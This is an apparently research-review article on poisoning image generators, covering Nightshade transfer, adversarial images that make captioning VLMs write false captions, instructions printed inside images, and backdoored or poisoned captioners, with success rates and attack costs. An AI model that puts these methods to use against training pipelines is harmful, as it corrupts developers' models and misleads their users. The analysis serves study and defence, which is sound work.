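An attacker needs an image encoder to make a Nightshade image, and it may differ from the one the developer uses. Wu and colleagues argue that a poison computed for one model is likely to have little effect on others. Measurements by Shan and colleagues suggest otherwise, although four researchers worked on both papers. Each attack in the results below used 200 poisons for a concept. The rows show the model used to make the images, and the columns show the model trained on them.

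| Poison made with | Model trained from scratch | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

When the two models differed, the attack succeeded 72–90% of the time. Images made with Stable Diffusion XL transferred best, possibly because a stronger model extracts more general features. For these four models, the measurements are stronger evidence than the later prediction, which Wu and colleagues didn't test.

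But all four models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer generators differ in ways that could weaken the transfer. The first Qwen-Image took its encoder from a model built for video. Its successor has a new encoder that shrinks each side of an image 16-fold instead of 8-fold. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, Alibaba also trained this encoder with a loss term that ties its features to the meaning of the image, which could make it respond more like a captioner's encoder. An alteration strong enough to give a dog the features of a cat might then also lead the captioner to write "cat". The caption would match the altered features, and the poison would fail.

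Qwen-Image and Z-Image also have a different training objective from older models. They predict a velocity, the direction from noise towards the finished image, rather than the noise itself. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) took poisons made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on other versions during textual inversion, a technique that teaches a generator a new word from a few pictures. The poisons worked about as well on a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that predicts noise, but did less damage to a version that predicts a velocity. These were not Nightshade images, which might be less affected by a change of objective because Nightshade's formula involves only the image encoder.

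An attacker can avoid the transfer problem when the target's encoder is public. *Z-Image* states that its model uses the FLUX encoder, which anyone can download. Images computed against that encoder would fit both generators. The attack could still fail, because the rest of the model and the training method also matter, but the attacker wouldn't have to guess the feature space, as they would with a closed generator.

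According to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, artists who use the released Nightshade app can choose the strength of the alteration, the time spent computing it and the concept to target, but not the generator. So they depend on the app's built-in models resembling whatever a developer trains next.

### When the captioner leaves out the name

A poison aimed at a word can't work if the word never appears in a caption. Names are the words most likely to be left out. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* gives plants and cartoon characters as examples and reports that Alibaba's captioner can't identify every character.

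The University of Chicago guide advises artists to choose one tag for each image and put it in the alt text, caption or nearby text. It recommends a specific tag where that helps, such as "supergirl" rather than "girl" for a picture of Supergirl. This works if the developer trains on web text. If a captioner instead writes "a girl in a red cape", the model learns to associate the altered features with "girl", a much more common word with many more clean images to outweigh the poison.

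Similarly, a poison meant for a fantasy artist's name may end up attached to "fantasy painting". Some of the damage might still reach the name through bleed-through. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art" in Stable Diffusion XL, the model also failed on prompts for a painting by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist. But this requires enough poison to corrupt the whole genre. A single artist's portfolio might be large enough to affect one name but far too small to corrupt a genre.

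When recaptioning removes an artist's name from the captions, the result may be a partial success for an artist who mainly wants to prevent imitation. A generator whose training data rarely pairs the name with the paintings is unlikely to learn the connection. Users could still imitate the style by describing it.

Keeping a small share of web captions has a less obvious effect on names. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 clean images whose alt text includes a given term, and 1,000 poisons with false alt text. If the term is "dog", the captioner also writes it for every clean image, but if the term is an artist's name, the captioner never writes it.

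| Original captions kept | False pairs | Correct pairs for "dog" | False share for "dog" | Correct pairs for the name | False share for the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 2,000 | 33% |
| 50% | 500 | 2,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 33% |
| 5% | 50 | 2,000 | 2% | 100 | 33% |
| 0% | 0 | 2,000 | 0% | 0 | The name never appears |

Mixing in synthetic captions lowers the share of false captions for "dog" but not for the name, because it removes correct and false captions containing the name at the same rate. If poisoning depends mainly on the share of false examples, as the evidence for image generators suggests, a 5% mixture protects common words but leaves names nearly as exposed as before. The model would also learn the name less well from so few examples, so the practical result is hard to predict. Obscure names take the fewest false examples to poison. If an artist has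 40 images in a dataset, adding 20 false ones produces the same 33% share.

Developers are now working to put names back into captions. Tencent's caption format has a field for specific characters, landmarks, brands and artworks, according to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report*. *Z-Image* describes how Alibaba goes further, showing the model more images of rare entities and particular artistic styles during fine-tuning. Any poisoned images that pass the stricter filters at that stage will also come up more often, though the ratio of poisoned to clean images for a name stays the same.

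Better captioners may have the same effect without any web text. Once a captioner can recognise a painter's work by sight, it will also name the painter in captions for Nightshade versions of the paintings, so the poisoned images will again be paired with the name they target.

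## Can an altered image make the captioning model write a false caption?

Yes, researchers have altered photographs of statues so that captioners described them as cats, and newer attacks also mislead commercial VLMs that the attacker can't inspect. Success rates vary widely, partly because studies use different standards for how wrong a caption must be to count as a success. The studies also don't cover Qwen3-VL, which several developers now use to caption training images.

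### How the attack works

A captioner usually has an image encoder, which turns the picture into numerical features, and a language model, which writes a caption from those features alone. Two pictures with nearly the same features will therefore get nearly the same caption, even if a person can easily tell them apart.

Wu and colleagues build their attack on this. Suppose an attacker wants the prompt "cat" to produce statues, and therefore needs pictures of statues with captions about cats. The attacker takes a photograph of a statue, x_s, and a photograph of a cat, x_c, and looks for the pixel change δ that gives

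min over δ of Dist( φ(x_s + δ), φ(x_c) ), subject to |δ| < ε

Here φ is the captioner's image encoder, Dist is the distance between two sets of features, and ε is the perturbation budget. Wu and colleagues mostly used a budget of 16/255, at which a person still sees a statue in the altered image. This budget lets each colour value change by up to 16 on its 0 to 255 scale, or about 6% of the full range.

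The formula resembles Nightshade's, but this attack alters a picture of a statue, whereas Nightshade would alter a picture of a cat. It also uses the captioner's encoder instead of the generator's, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the generator.

The attacker also does not choose the wording of the caption. The formula contains no text, so the captioner writes roughly what it would have written for the cat photograph. Wu and colleagues took this method from earlier research. They preferred it to methods that aim for a particular sentence because it misled captioners more reliably and produced false captions detailed enough to pass a filter that removes vague descriptions. The false captions averaged about 120 characters, similar to the captions for unaltered images.

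### Results when the attacker has the captioner

Wu and colleagues first tested the white-box case, in which the attacker can inspect the captioner. They count an attack on the statue photograph as successful only if the caption meets three conditions:

1. It doesn't contain the word "statue".
2. It does contain the word "cat".
3. It fits the cat photograph better than the statue photograph, according to CLIP.

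The miscaptioning rate is the share of altered images that meet all three conditions. "A statue of a cat" would fail the first. The third is meant to catch captions that use related words, such as one that mentions a cat but mostly describes a marble sculpture. A strict test is appropriate because a caption that still names the real object makes a weaker poison.

The researchers attacked LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, three public VLMs that developers have used to caption training images. The images came from LAION-Aesthetic and Photo-Concept-Bucket, which has many high-resolution photographs. For each collection, the researchers picked 25 pairs of common concepts, such as cat and statue or firework and drone.

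| Captioner | Miscaptioning rate, LAION-Aesthetic | Miscaptioning rate, Photo-Concept-Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | 89% |
| BLIP-3 | 71% | 93% |
| CogVLM | 72% | 91% |

The choice of images mattered more than the choice of captioner. Many LAION-Aesthetic images show a single object against an empty background, and Wu and colleagues suggest that such images leave less room to hide the changes.

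When the attack worked, the caption was usually entirely wrong. Wu and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each caption fitted the two photographs, then subtracted the statue score from the cat score. Captions of unaltered statues scored about −27, so a perfect attack would score about +27. About 90% of the altered images scored above 15 and 75% above 20. Only about 1% scored near zero, where a caption would describe a mixture of cat and statue.

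The instruction given to the captioner made little difference. Wu and colleagues tried five on CogVLM, from a request for as few words as possible to a request for the most detailed caption. In each case, the false captions fitted the attacker's chosen photograph 94–98% as well as CogVLM's own captions for that photograph did. One would expect this if the attack changes the features before the language model starts writing. A developer who generates both short and long captions for each image would therefore probably get false ones at every length.

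The size of the change to the image mattered more. Against CogVLM, the attack began to work at a maximum change of about 4/255 and reached 91% at 16/255. Doubling the limit to 32/255 added little. At 2/255, the captions fitted the attacker's photograph only 60% as well as the genuine captions did.

Other white-box studies report high success rates. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), attacks that aimed for a specific caption succeeded nearly 100% of the time on LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder. Encoders hardened against such attacks resisted them better.

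*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) removed the need to compute a new change for every picture. The attack alters 7 of the 577 small squares into which the captioner BLIP divides an image, or about 1.2% of the area. Parekh computed each pattern on 20 photographs and then applied it to 50 new ones. The patterns produced the chosen caption, such as "a picture of a balloon", 94–96% of the time. An attacker could add such a pattern to thousands of images with almost no extra effort. But the method doesn't limit how strongly it changes the pixels inside those squares, so people may notice the changes. Parekh also tested it only on BLIP, the old captioner from the Nightshade experiment.

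### Results when the attacker doesn't have the captioner

In the black-box case, the attacker can't inspect the captioner and has to compute the change to the image on other models. With the basic attack, images made for one VLM fooled another less than 1% of the time, because the changes exploited details specific to the first model's encoder.

Wu and colleagues therefore optimised each image against eight public encoders at once:

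min over δ of the average over k of Dist( φ_k(x_s + δ), φ_k(x_c) ), subject to |δ| < ε

Each φ_k is one of the eight encoders. A change that moves the statue towards the cat in all eight is more likely to do so in a ninth. The optimisation method also avoids solutions that work only for a very particular set of pixels. The budget stayed at 16/255.

| Captioner | Miscaptioning rate, black-box |
|---|---|
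| LLaVA | 73% |
| BLIP-3 | 81% |
| CogVLM | 19% |
| Microsoft Azure AI | 42% |
| Google Vertex AI | 45% |

Results varied widely among the public captioners. Wu and colleagues think CogVLM resisted because its encoder is newer and differs more from the eight. LLaVA's rate may be high because it normally uses a CLIP encoder from OpenAI, and four of the eight were also OpenAI's, so its test may not have been fully black-box.

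These experiments also used only four pairs of concepts, which Wu and colleagues had selected earlier because the basic attack worked best on them. An attacker can choose easy pairs too, but someone who wants to corrupt a particular word may succeed less often than these rates suggest.

The paper's abstract reports a figure of "over 73%" for the commercial services. This is the poisoning success rate after Wu and colleagues trained an image generator on clean images and only those altered images that had already fooled the service. The miscaptioning rate, which is the chance that a new altered image would fool the service, was lower, at 42% or 45%.

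An attacker can make the same selection, however, because both services caption images for anyone who pays. Microsoft charged $0.60 per 1,000 captions and Google $1.50. At the measured success rates, an attacker who wants 1,000 working images would have to make about 2,400 for Microsoft's service or 2,200 for Google's. With the five queries per image that Wu and colleagues allowed, the fees would be about $7 and $17. Computing the images would probably cost more than testing them. An attacker can't run this check on a captioner that a company keeps entirely in-house, and would have to post the failures along with the successes.

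Wu and colleagues sent their findings and sample images to researchers at Microsoft and Google. Microsoft acknowledged the material and later replied that the work had no security impact. Wu and colleagues don't report an assessment from Google.

### Do newer VLMs resist?

LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since moved to much stronger captioners. Attacks have also improved. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) optimised images against five public encoders, then tested them on VLMs they had not used in the optimisation.

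Their attack matches both the picture's overall features and the features of its parts. It groups the patches of each image into ten clusters and pairs similar clusters, giving less weight to poor matches. During optimisation it also varies the brightness and colour balance, so that the change doesn't depend on exact pixel values. In a smaller test on six commercial models, the full attack had an average success rate of 86%, compared with 69% without matching parts and 68% without varying brightness and colour.

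Jia and colleagues ran the main experiments on 1,000 random pairs of images, with the usual perturbation limit of 16/255. Each VLM captioned the altered image and the picture it was meant to resemble, and GPT-4o scored how similar the two captions were. They counted a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 as success, reasoning that the captions then share a main subject. The table compares their attack with the better of two other recent attacks.

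| VLM | Better of two recent attacks | Attack by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71% | 82% |

Newer models were not consistently harder to fool. The attack's success rate fell from 82% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 76% on Opus 5, but rose from 78% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81% on 3.7 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that a different attack's success rate rose from 69% on Claude 4.6 to 77% on Claude 4.7.

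### How wrong are the captions?

A similarity score of 0.5 is a looser standard than Wu and colleagues' three conditions because it doesn't require the caption to leave out the real object. A caption that describes a cat sitting next to a statue might pass, although it would make a poor poison.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, show how much an attack's measured success depends on the standard for success. Their attack covers one part of the image at a time with a grey square and asks a VLM to describe the rest. It then concentrates the pixel changes where covering the image affected the description most. In the stronger version, the attacker queries the target VLM itself, 121 times per image. They tested the attack on 100 pairs of images with a lenient threshold of 0.3, but also reported results at stricter thresholds.

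| Test of the caption | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| Similarity of at least 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |
| At least one of three keywords | 91% | 80% | 78% |
| At least two of three keywords | 39% | 29% | 28% |
| All three keywords | 22% | 17% | 13% |

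The keywords describe the picture the attacker wanted the VLM to see. Most captions mentioned or implied one of them, but far fewer contained two, so the captions tended to describe the attacker's picture only in part.

The lenient threshold of 0.3 did, however, give nearly the same match rate as human judges for the version of the attack that never queries the target model. Three people judged 300 responses without knowing their scores and decided that 78% matched the intended content, compared with 79% according to the threshold.

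An attacker can rarely control the whole caption that a current commercial model writes. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results for a strict threshold of 0.9, which requires the two captions to be almost equivalent. Its attack succeeded 3–4% of the time on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 4% on Gemini 3 Flash and 12% on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

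But a poisoner doesn't need a caption that passes the 0.9 similarity test. Suppose the attacker wants an altered image of a statue to be captioned like a photograph of a tabby cat asleep on a red sofa. The caption "a grey cat on a chair" gets most of the details wrong and would probably fail the test, yet it still teaches the generator to associate "cat" with a statue. The caption "an animal on a red sofa" may score reasonably well for similarity but does little to change what the generator learns about the word "cat". None of these newer studies reports the useful figure for poisoning, which is how often the caption names the attacker's concept and omits the real one. The 0.5 threshold is probably the nearest substitute.

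Some studies only try to make captions worse. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), an attack succeeds if the caption's CLIP score for the image drops below a reference level. About 68% of attacks on Claude 3.5 and 67% on GPT-4o succeeded. The resulting captions may be vague, or wrong in a different way for each image, so an attacker couldn't rely on them to teach a text-to-image model a new meaning for a word.

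### How far to trust the newer rates

The two October studies report very different success rates against Claude Sonnet 4.6. At a threshold of 0.5, Jia and colleagues report 74% and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 31%. They used different attacks, but their results also differ for M-Attack, an older attack that both teams ran for comparison. Jia and colleagues measured 43% for it at the 0.5 threshold, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9% at the easier threshold of 0.3. Both teams used the same image collections and budget, and 300 optimisation steps. They used different encoders, captioning instructions and numbers of image pairs, so small choices in the set-up evidently have large effects, and any single percentage is only a rough guide.

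The budget also matters more for these models than it did for CogVLM. At a budget of 8/255, the attack by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-5, 46% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and at most 5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, even at the 0.3 threshold. At 4/255, the rates fell to 26%, 11% and 1%. An attacker who wants to keep an artwork looking nearly unchanged would have little success without access to the captioner.

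Asking the model to reason before it answers doesn't seem to help much. The version of the attack that never queries the target model succeeded 64% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking and 60% with it.

Both studies used images of only 224 by 224 pixels, whereas Wu and colleagues used 1,024 by 1,024. Modern captioners can examine large images in much more detail, and neither study shows whether the black-box attacks work as well at the larger size.

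The biggest gap in the evidence concerns Qwen3-VL, the captioner that Microsoft, JD and Inclusion AI chose. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used it only to find the parts of a picture worth changing. The closest results are for its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, on which Jia and colleagues reached 82% for both the 7-billion and the 72-billion-parameter versions. Because the two sizes gave almost the same result, a larger captioner from the same family may offer no extra protection.

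Qwen3-VL is public, so an attacker could also optimise images directly against its encoder, as Wu and colleagues did with the older captioners. These black-box tests leave out that advantage. White-box attacks have been much more reliable than black-box ones, and I expect the same with Qwen3-VL, but nobody in these studies tested this.

### Writing in the picture

Because developers have captioners transcribe lettering, an attacker can also put words into a caption by printing them on the image, without optimisation or any knowledge of the captioner. But printing "dog" across a photograph of a cat would probably not meet the three conditions of Wu and colleagues, because the caption would still name the cat. The generator would mainly learn what the printed word "dog" looks like.

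The attack is more likely to work when the writing adds a detail that can't be checked against the rest of the picture. For example, if an attacker adds a well-known artist's signature to ordinary fantasy paintings, the captioner may credit them to that artist, because real signatures identify the painter. This would have much the same effect as a false name in the alt text, but it would also reach developers who discard all web text.

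The writing in the image could also be an instruction, such as a request to describe the picture as a dog. The captioner's language model would receive the developer's instruction as text and the attacker's as part of the image, and it might follow the attacker's. None of the studies discussed here measured how often captioners follow such instructions or treat a false signature as real. Visible lettering is easier to detect than a change of a few brightness levels, especially for developers who already run text recognition on every image.

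### Poisoning the captioner itself

The attacks so far require the attacker to alter every image they want falsely captioned. If the attacker can poison the captioner's own training data, the captioner may also write false captions for unaltered images.

In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used altered training images to make LLaVA-1.5 write false captions. In one experiment, they tried to make it mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. They changed the pixels in photographs of Biden, by at most 8/255 of their range, until the image encoder encoded the photographs with features close to those of Trump photographs. They paired each altered photograph with a text that accurately described the picture and named Biden. A person who checked these pairs would find nothing wrong, but during training the model learned to connect Trump's features with Biden's name. It then applied that name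 to new, unaltered photographs of Trump.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,500 clean image descriptions mixed with the poisons. With 50 poisons, about 1.4% of the data, the model gave the wrong name more than 95% of the time. In a second experiment, 50 poisons made it mistake a car's check-engine light for the low-fuel light more than 80% of the time, and 30 poisons did so more than 60% of the time. The model's scores on two standard benchmarks barely changed, so a developer's routine tests would probably not reveal the problem.

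The attacker doesn't need the exact model they are targeting. Poisons made with two other VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, were less effective on LLaVA-1.5 but mostly still worked.

A captioner poisoned in this way would be far more damaging than a set of altered images. If it has learned to call cats dogs, it will mislabel every cat photograph in the collection, including the unaltered ones.

However, 50 poisons had a large effect partly because the fine-tuning set was so small. If the effect depends on the share of poisoned examples, an attacker would need 14,000 poisons to make up the same 1.4% of a million-image set. Xu and colleagues didn't test sets of that size. They measured success with direct questions such as "Who is this person?", whereas a model asked for a caption can more easily leave the name out. The attacker would also have to get both images and texts into the captioner's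 training data, which is harder than posting pictures for a crawler to find.

Other researchers have added hidden triggers to captioners, which then behave normally except on marked images. *TokenSwap* (2025) describes captioners that swap the subject and object when an image contains a small patch of noise, so "a dog chasing a cat" becomes "a cat chasing a dog". By default, though, half of the training examples in that study were poisoned, and an outsider is unlikely to be able to poison that many.

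The attack in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) is more flexible. The attacker encodes a caption in the trigger, and the poisoned captioner writes that caption. The attacker can choose new captions long after training has finished, so they would have to poison the captioner only once to control the captions of any images posted later.

Poison can also enter later, when developers train a VLM to prefer good answers over bad ones. *DPOison-VL* (2026) studies this route for public VLMs whose preference data comes from several sources, including outside contributors. As with Shadowcast, the attacker wants the model to give a false answer about unaltered images of a chosen subject while still answering correctly about everything else.

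## Do the false captions then poison the image generator?

False captions do poison the image generator, at least in the laboratory. After Wu and colleagues trained three image generators on miscaptioned pictures, the generators failed to draw the targeted concepts 94–99% of the time. But false pairs made up a quarter of the training data in those tests, and the captioner had already miscaptioned every altered image used. Nobody has shown that the attack works on a model trained on hundreds of millions of images, and there is no publicly confirmed case in a deployed model.

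### The fine-tuning experiments

Wu and colleagues continued training three finished generators, each on 12,500 image-caption pairs. They attacked 25 concepts at once, with 125 miscaptioned images for each.

They then prompted each generator with captions kept out of the training set and made ten images for each targeted concept. They scored the images much as Shan and colleagues had, with a CLIP model choosing among 100 common concepts. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed this test about 9% of the time. Wu and colleagues give no figure for clean versions of the other two models.

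The table sets the results beside their mismatched-caption baseline, which used unaltered versions of the same images.

| Generator | Success rate, miscaptioned images | Success rate, ordinary images with false captions | Passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% | about 100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 94% | 93% | about 50 |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% | about 25 |

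The last column follows from the training settings. Each model trained for 5,000 steps, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 processed 256 images per step, or 1.28 million in total. It therefore processed each poisoned image about 100 times. Large training runs repeat their data much less. *i1* (2026) describes an open text-to-image model that, by the paper's figures, trained on 88 million different images about three times each.

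Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, since FLUX made the fewest passes and had the highest failure rate. It also has a different architecture and about 14 times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the experiment doesn't show how much the number of passes matters.

### How the dose changes the result

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned several copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on sets containing different numbers of miscaptioned images. The shares below are correct only if they attacked all 25 concepts each time and kept each set at 12,500 pairs.

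| Miscaptioned images per concept | Share of the fine-tuning set | Poisoning success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 25 | 5% | 58% |
| 50 | 10% | 82% |
| 75 | 15% | 87% |
| 100 | 20% | 89% |
| 125 | 25% | 95% |

The first 25 images had by far the largest effect. They alone would make the generator unreliable for the targeted word, since more than half of the images it produced for that word would show something else.

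Twenty-five images is a small number, but the set also contained few accurate examples of each targeted concept. Wu and colleagues don't report how many, but if the 9,375 clean pairs in the main experiment were spread evenly over the 100 most common concepts, each had about 94, fewer than the 125 false ones.

A high overall share of poison may not be necessary. In their test of commercial captioners, Wu and colleagues attacked only four concepts. Poison made up 4% of the data, assuming 125 images per concept and a fine-tuning set of the usual size. The success rate was still 82% with captions from Microsoft's service and 73% with Google's. Both rates are below the 95% in the main experiment, perhaps because the captions matched the attacker's chosen pictures less closely. But they suggest that the balance of true and false examples for a concept matters more than the total amount of poison.

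### Were the altered images stronger than ordinary ones?

The altered images were usually more effective than the other kind of poison, but not by much. Wu and colleagues compared the two on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using two image collections and three captioners. The altered images did better in all six combinations, by between 1 and 10 percentage points and by about 6 on average. They were only one point ahead on Stable Diffusion XL and were one point behind on FLUX.

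Wu and colleagues give each Stable Diffusion 2.1 rate a margin of one or two points. Chance variation among the 250 generated images would produce a margin of that size, so the margin probably doesn't include variation between training runs. A one-point gap is therefore no evidence of a real difference, but six results in the same direction are harder to dismiss.

Their explanation is that the pixel changes make an image harder for the generator to predict. A larger prediction error changes the model's weights more, so the model would learn the false association faster from each altered image. They checked part of this by measuring the training loss on an unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the altered pairs had a higher loss than the ordinary mismatched pairs.

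This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it. Wu and colleagues measured the loss on only one generator, and didn't test whether the difference in loss disappears on FLUX, as the advantage did. A high loss also doesn't guarantee that the model learns the falsehood the attacker wants, because some of the error may come from the added noise. The captions may also have differed, since the captioner wrote those for the altered images and the researchers changed those for the unaltered images by hand. A cleaner test would give each unaltered image the caption that the captioner wrote for its altered copy.

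The difference hardly matters to an attacker, because once the false caption is in the training set, the image and its caption poison the generator about as well as an ordinary mismatched pair does.

### A changed concept or a damaged model?

The success rate doesn't distinguish a clear picture of the wrong object from a blur, so some of the failures might come from general damage to the model rather than from a new meaning for the targeted word.

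Such damage does occur when attackers target many concepts at once. Ding and colleagues call it model implosion. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with 40 mismatched pairs for each poisoned concept, and measured how often the generated images matched their prompts.

| Poisoned concepts | Share of the fine-tuning set | Accuracy on poisoned concepts | Accuracy on untouched concepts |
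|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 64% | 66% |
| 250 | 20% | 43% | 44% |
| 500 | 40% | 37% | 34% |

The model became almost as bad at generating unattacked concepts as attacked ones. Ding and colleagues attribute this to cross-attention, which has to learn many contradictory links between words and pictures. Once there are too many contradictions, they argue, it learns a kind of average that resembles nothing in particular. When they poisoned a single concept, the model generated the others almost as well as before.

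Wu and colleagues' experiment falls between these cases. They poisoned only 25 concepts, but they used more false images for each, and false images made up a larger share of the set than in the 100-concept test. They don't report how well the poisoned models drew the other 75 common concepts, a result that would have settled the matter.

I think general damage explains only a small part of Wu and colleagues' result. They observed that the poisoned models often drew exactly what the attacker wanted, although they didn't count how often. The attacks through commercial captioners also worked with four poisoned concepts, too few to make implosion likely. A copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on unaltered images, with captions from several VLMs, failed only 10% of the time, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause.

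The distinction matters more to some attackers than to others. An artist who wants to discourage scraping may be content with a model that draws everything badly, but someone who wants "cat" to produce statues needs the rest of the model to keep working. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) treats implosion as an obstacle to planting many hidden triggers in one model and proposes a way to avoid it.

The success rate can also understate the damage. In their Nightshade experiments, Shan and colleagues asked people whether images that the classifier had accepted as correct, such as a dog with six legs, were usable. With 25 poisons, people considered only 40% usable, and with 50 poisons only 20%.

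### Training from scratch

Fine-tuning starts from a model that can already generate images of cats. Wu and colleagues also trained one model from scratch, using the Stable Diffusion 1.5 design and about 500,000 LAION-Aesthetic images captioned by LLaVA. They included 500 miscaptioned images for each of 25 concepts, and the poisoning success rate was 97%.

The 12,500 poisoned images made up 2.5% of this set, a tenth of the share in the fine-tuning experiments. The false examples for each targeted concept made up 0.1% of the set. The word "dog" appears in about the same share of LAION-Aesthetic's original captions, so a concept that common would have roughly as many false examples as true ones. The most common concepts in LLaVA's captions probably had more true examples than false ones.

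The 97% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues don't report results for a clean model trained in the same way. Counting repeats, their model trained on only 2.56 million images, about 1% as many as the *i1* model. A clean model with so little training might also have drawn many concepts badly, and the test would have counted those failures as successful poisoning.

Shan and colleagues' from-scratch tests make the result more believable because their clean model rarely failed. Their mismatched-caption results look much like those of Wu and colleagues when each concept's poison is measured as a share of the training set.

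| Experiment | Poisons per concept | Training pairs | Share per concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, Shan and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 92% |
| From scratch, Wu and colleagues (miscaptioned) | 500 | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 97% |
| Update, Shan and colleagues | 750 | 100,000 | 0.75% | 85% |
| Update, Wu and colleagues (mismatched) | 125 | 12,500 | 1% | 85% |

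The number of poisons differed sixfold between the two updates, but their shares of the training data were close and the success rates were equal. This fits the view that share matters more than number in image generators. However, the two teams used different images, models and training settings, so the comparison isn't controlled. The appendix by Shan and colleagues also gives 50,000 pairs for the update, which would double their share of poisons to 1.5%.

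### What follows for a large model?

Current generators train on far more data than any of these experiments used. *Lens* (2026), for example, describes a model whose developers kept about 800 million images after filtering. Nobody has measured how the attack scales, so the number of miscaptioned images an attacker would need for a dataset of that size is unknown.

The estimates below show how much the assumption matters. The first uses the same dose as Wu and colleagues did when training from scratch, and the second uses the same share of the data. The other two use the ratio from Shan and colleagues' test, in which 1,000 mismatched captions overcame 2,260 clean images related to the concept. I apply that ratio to their counts from LAION-Aesthetic, where "dragon" and related words account for 0.104% of the data and "alien" and related words for 0.012%.

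| Assumption | Poisons needed among 88 million images | Poisons needed among 800 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number matters | 500 | 500 |
| The share of the whole set matters | 88,000 | 800,000 |
| The ratio to clean images matters, "dragon" | 41,000 | 370,000 |
| The ratio to clean images matters, "alien" | 4,700 | 42,000 |

The first assumption fits the evidence from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents worked on both the smallest model and the largest, which trained on over 20 times more clean data. But for an image generator the last two rows are probably more realistic, because false captions for an everyday word have to outweigh many accurate ones.

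Even these figures are rough guesses. Modern captions are longer than alt text and mention more things, so the number of clean examples for a word may be much higher. The figures also include only altered images that fool the captioner, pass the filters and reach the training set. Fewer than half of the altered images fooled the commercial captioners.

The experiments show that a false caption from a VLM is as harmful as one from a web page, so a developer can't assume that a synthetic caption is safe. They don't show that 125 altered photographs could corrupt the concept "dog" in a leading commercial generator. Rarer concepts are still easier to poison, as long as the captioner uses their names.

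Smaller training sets would help the attacker too. The *i1* team cut its data from 88 million different images to 4.4 million, repeated them more often, and saw only a slight loss of quality. An attacker would need only 4,400 images to make up 0.1% of a set that size. Developers who train on less data can choose it more carefully, but any poison they miss has more influence.

The same is true when a company updates a finished model on a small batch of new images, and the damage may last. After Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 Nightshade images and then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. Wu and colleagues didn't run this test with miscaptioned images, but the false association might also persist.

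### Replications and real-world cases

No one appears to have independently replicated the whole attack, from altered image to false caption to poisoned generator. The two closest sets of experiments, on Nightshade and on miscaptioning, come from overlapping teams at the University of Chicago. Other groups have confirmed that altered images can mislead newer VLMs, but they did not test whether the resulting captions poison a generator.

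Later work has mostly studied other attacks. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues but deals with poisoned plug-ins for image generators. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) hid faint logos in pictures and found that image-editing models sometimes drew them visibly on objects such as cars. In one version, where the attacker distributes a generator that adds the hidden logos, the logos appeared in 32% of the edited images. This is further evidence that a nearly invisible change can influence another model, but the attack uses neither false captions nor poisoned web data.

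No one has publicly confirmed that Nightshade or a miscaptioning attack damaged a deployed generator. This isn't strong evidence that no attack has had any effect. Companies rarely disclose their training data, and an outsider who sees a generator draw a strange dog can't tell whether poison, a bad caption or ordinary error caused it. A developer who finds serious damage before release can also return to an earlier version of the model without the public hearing of it. Ding and colleagues consider such a rollback the practical remedy for implosion.

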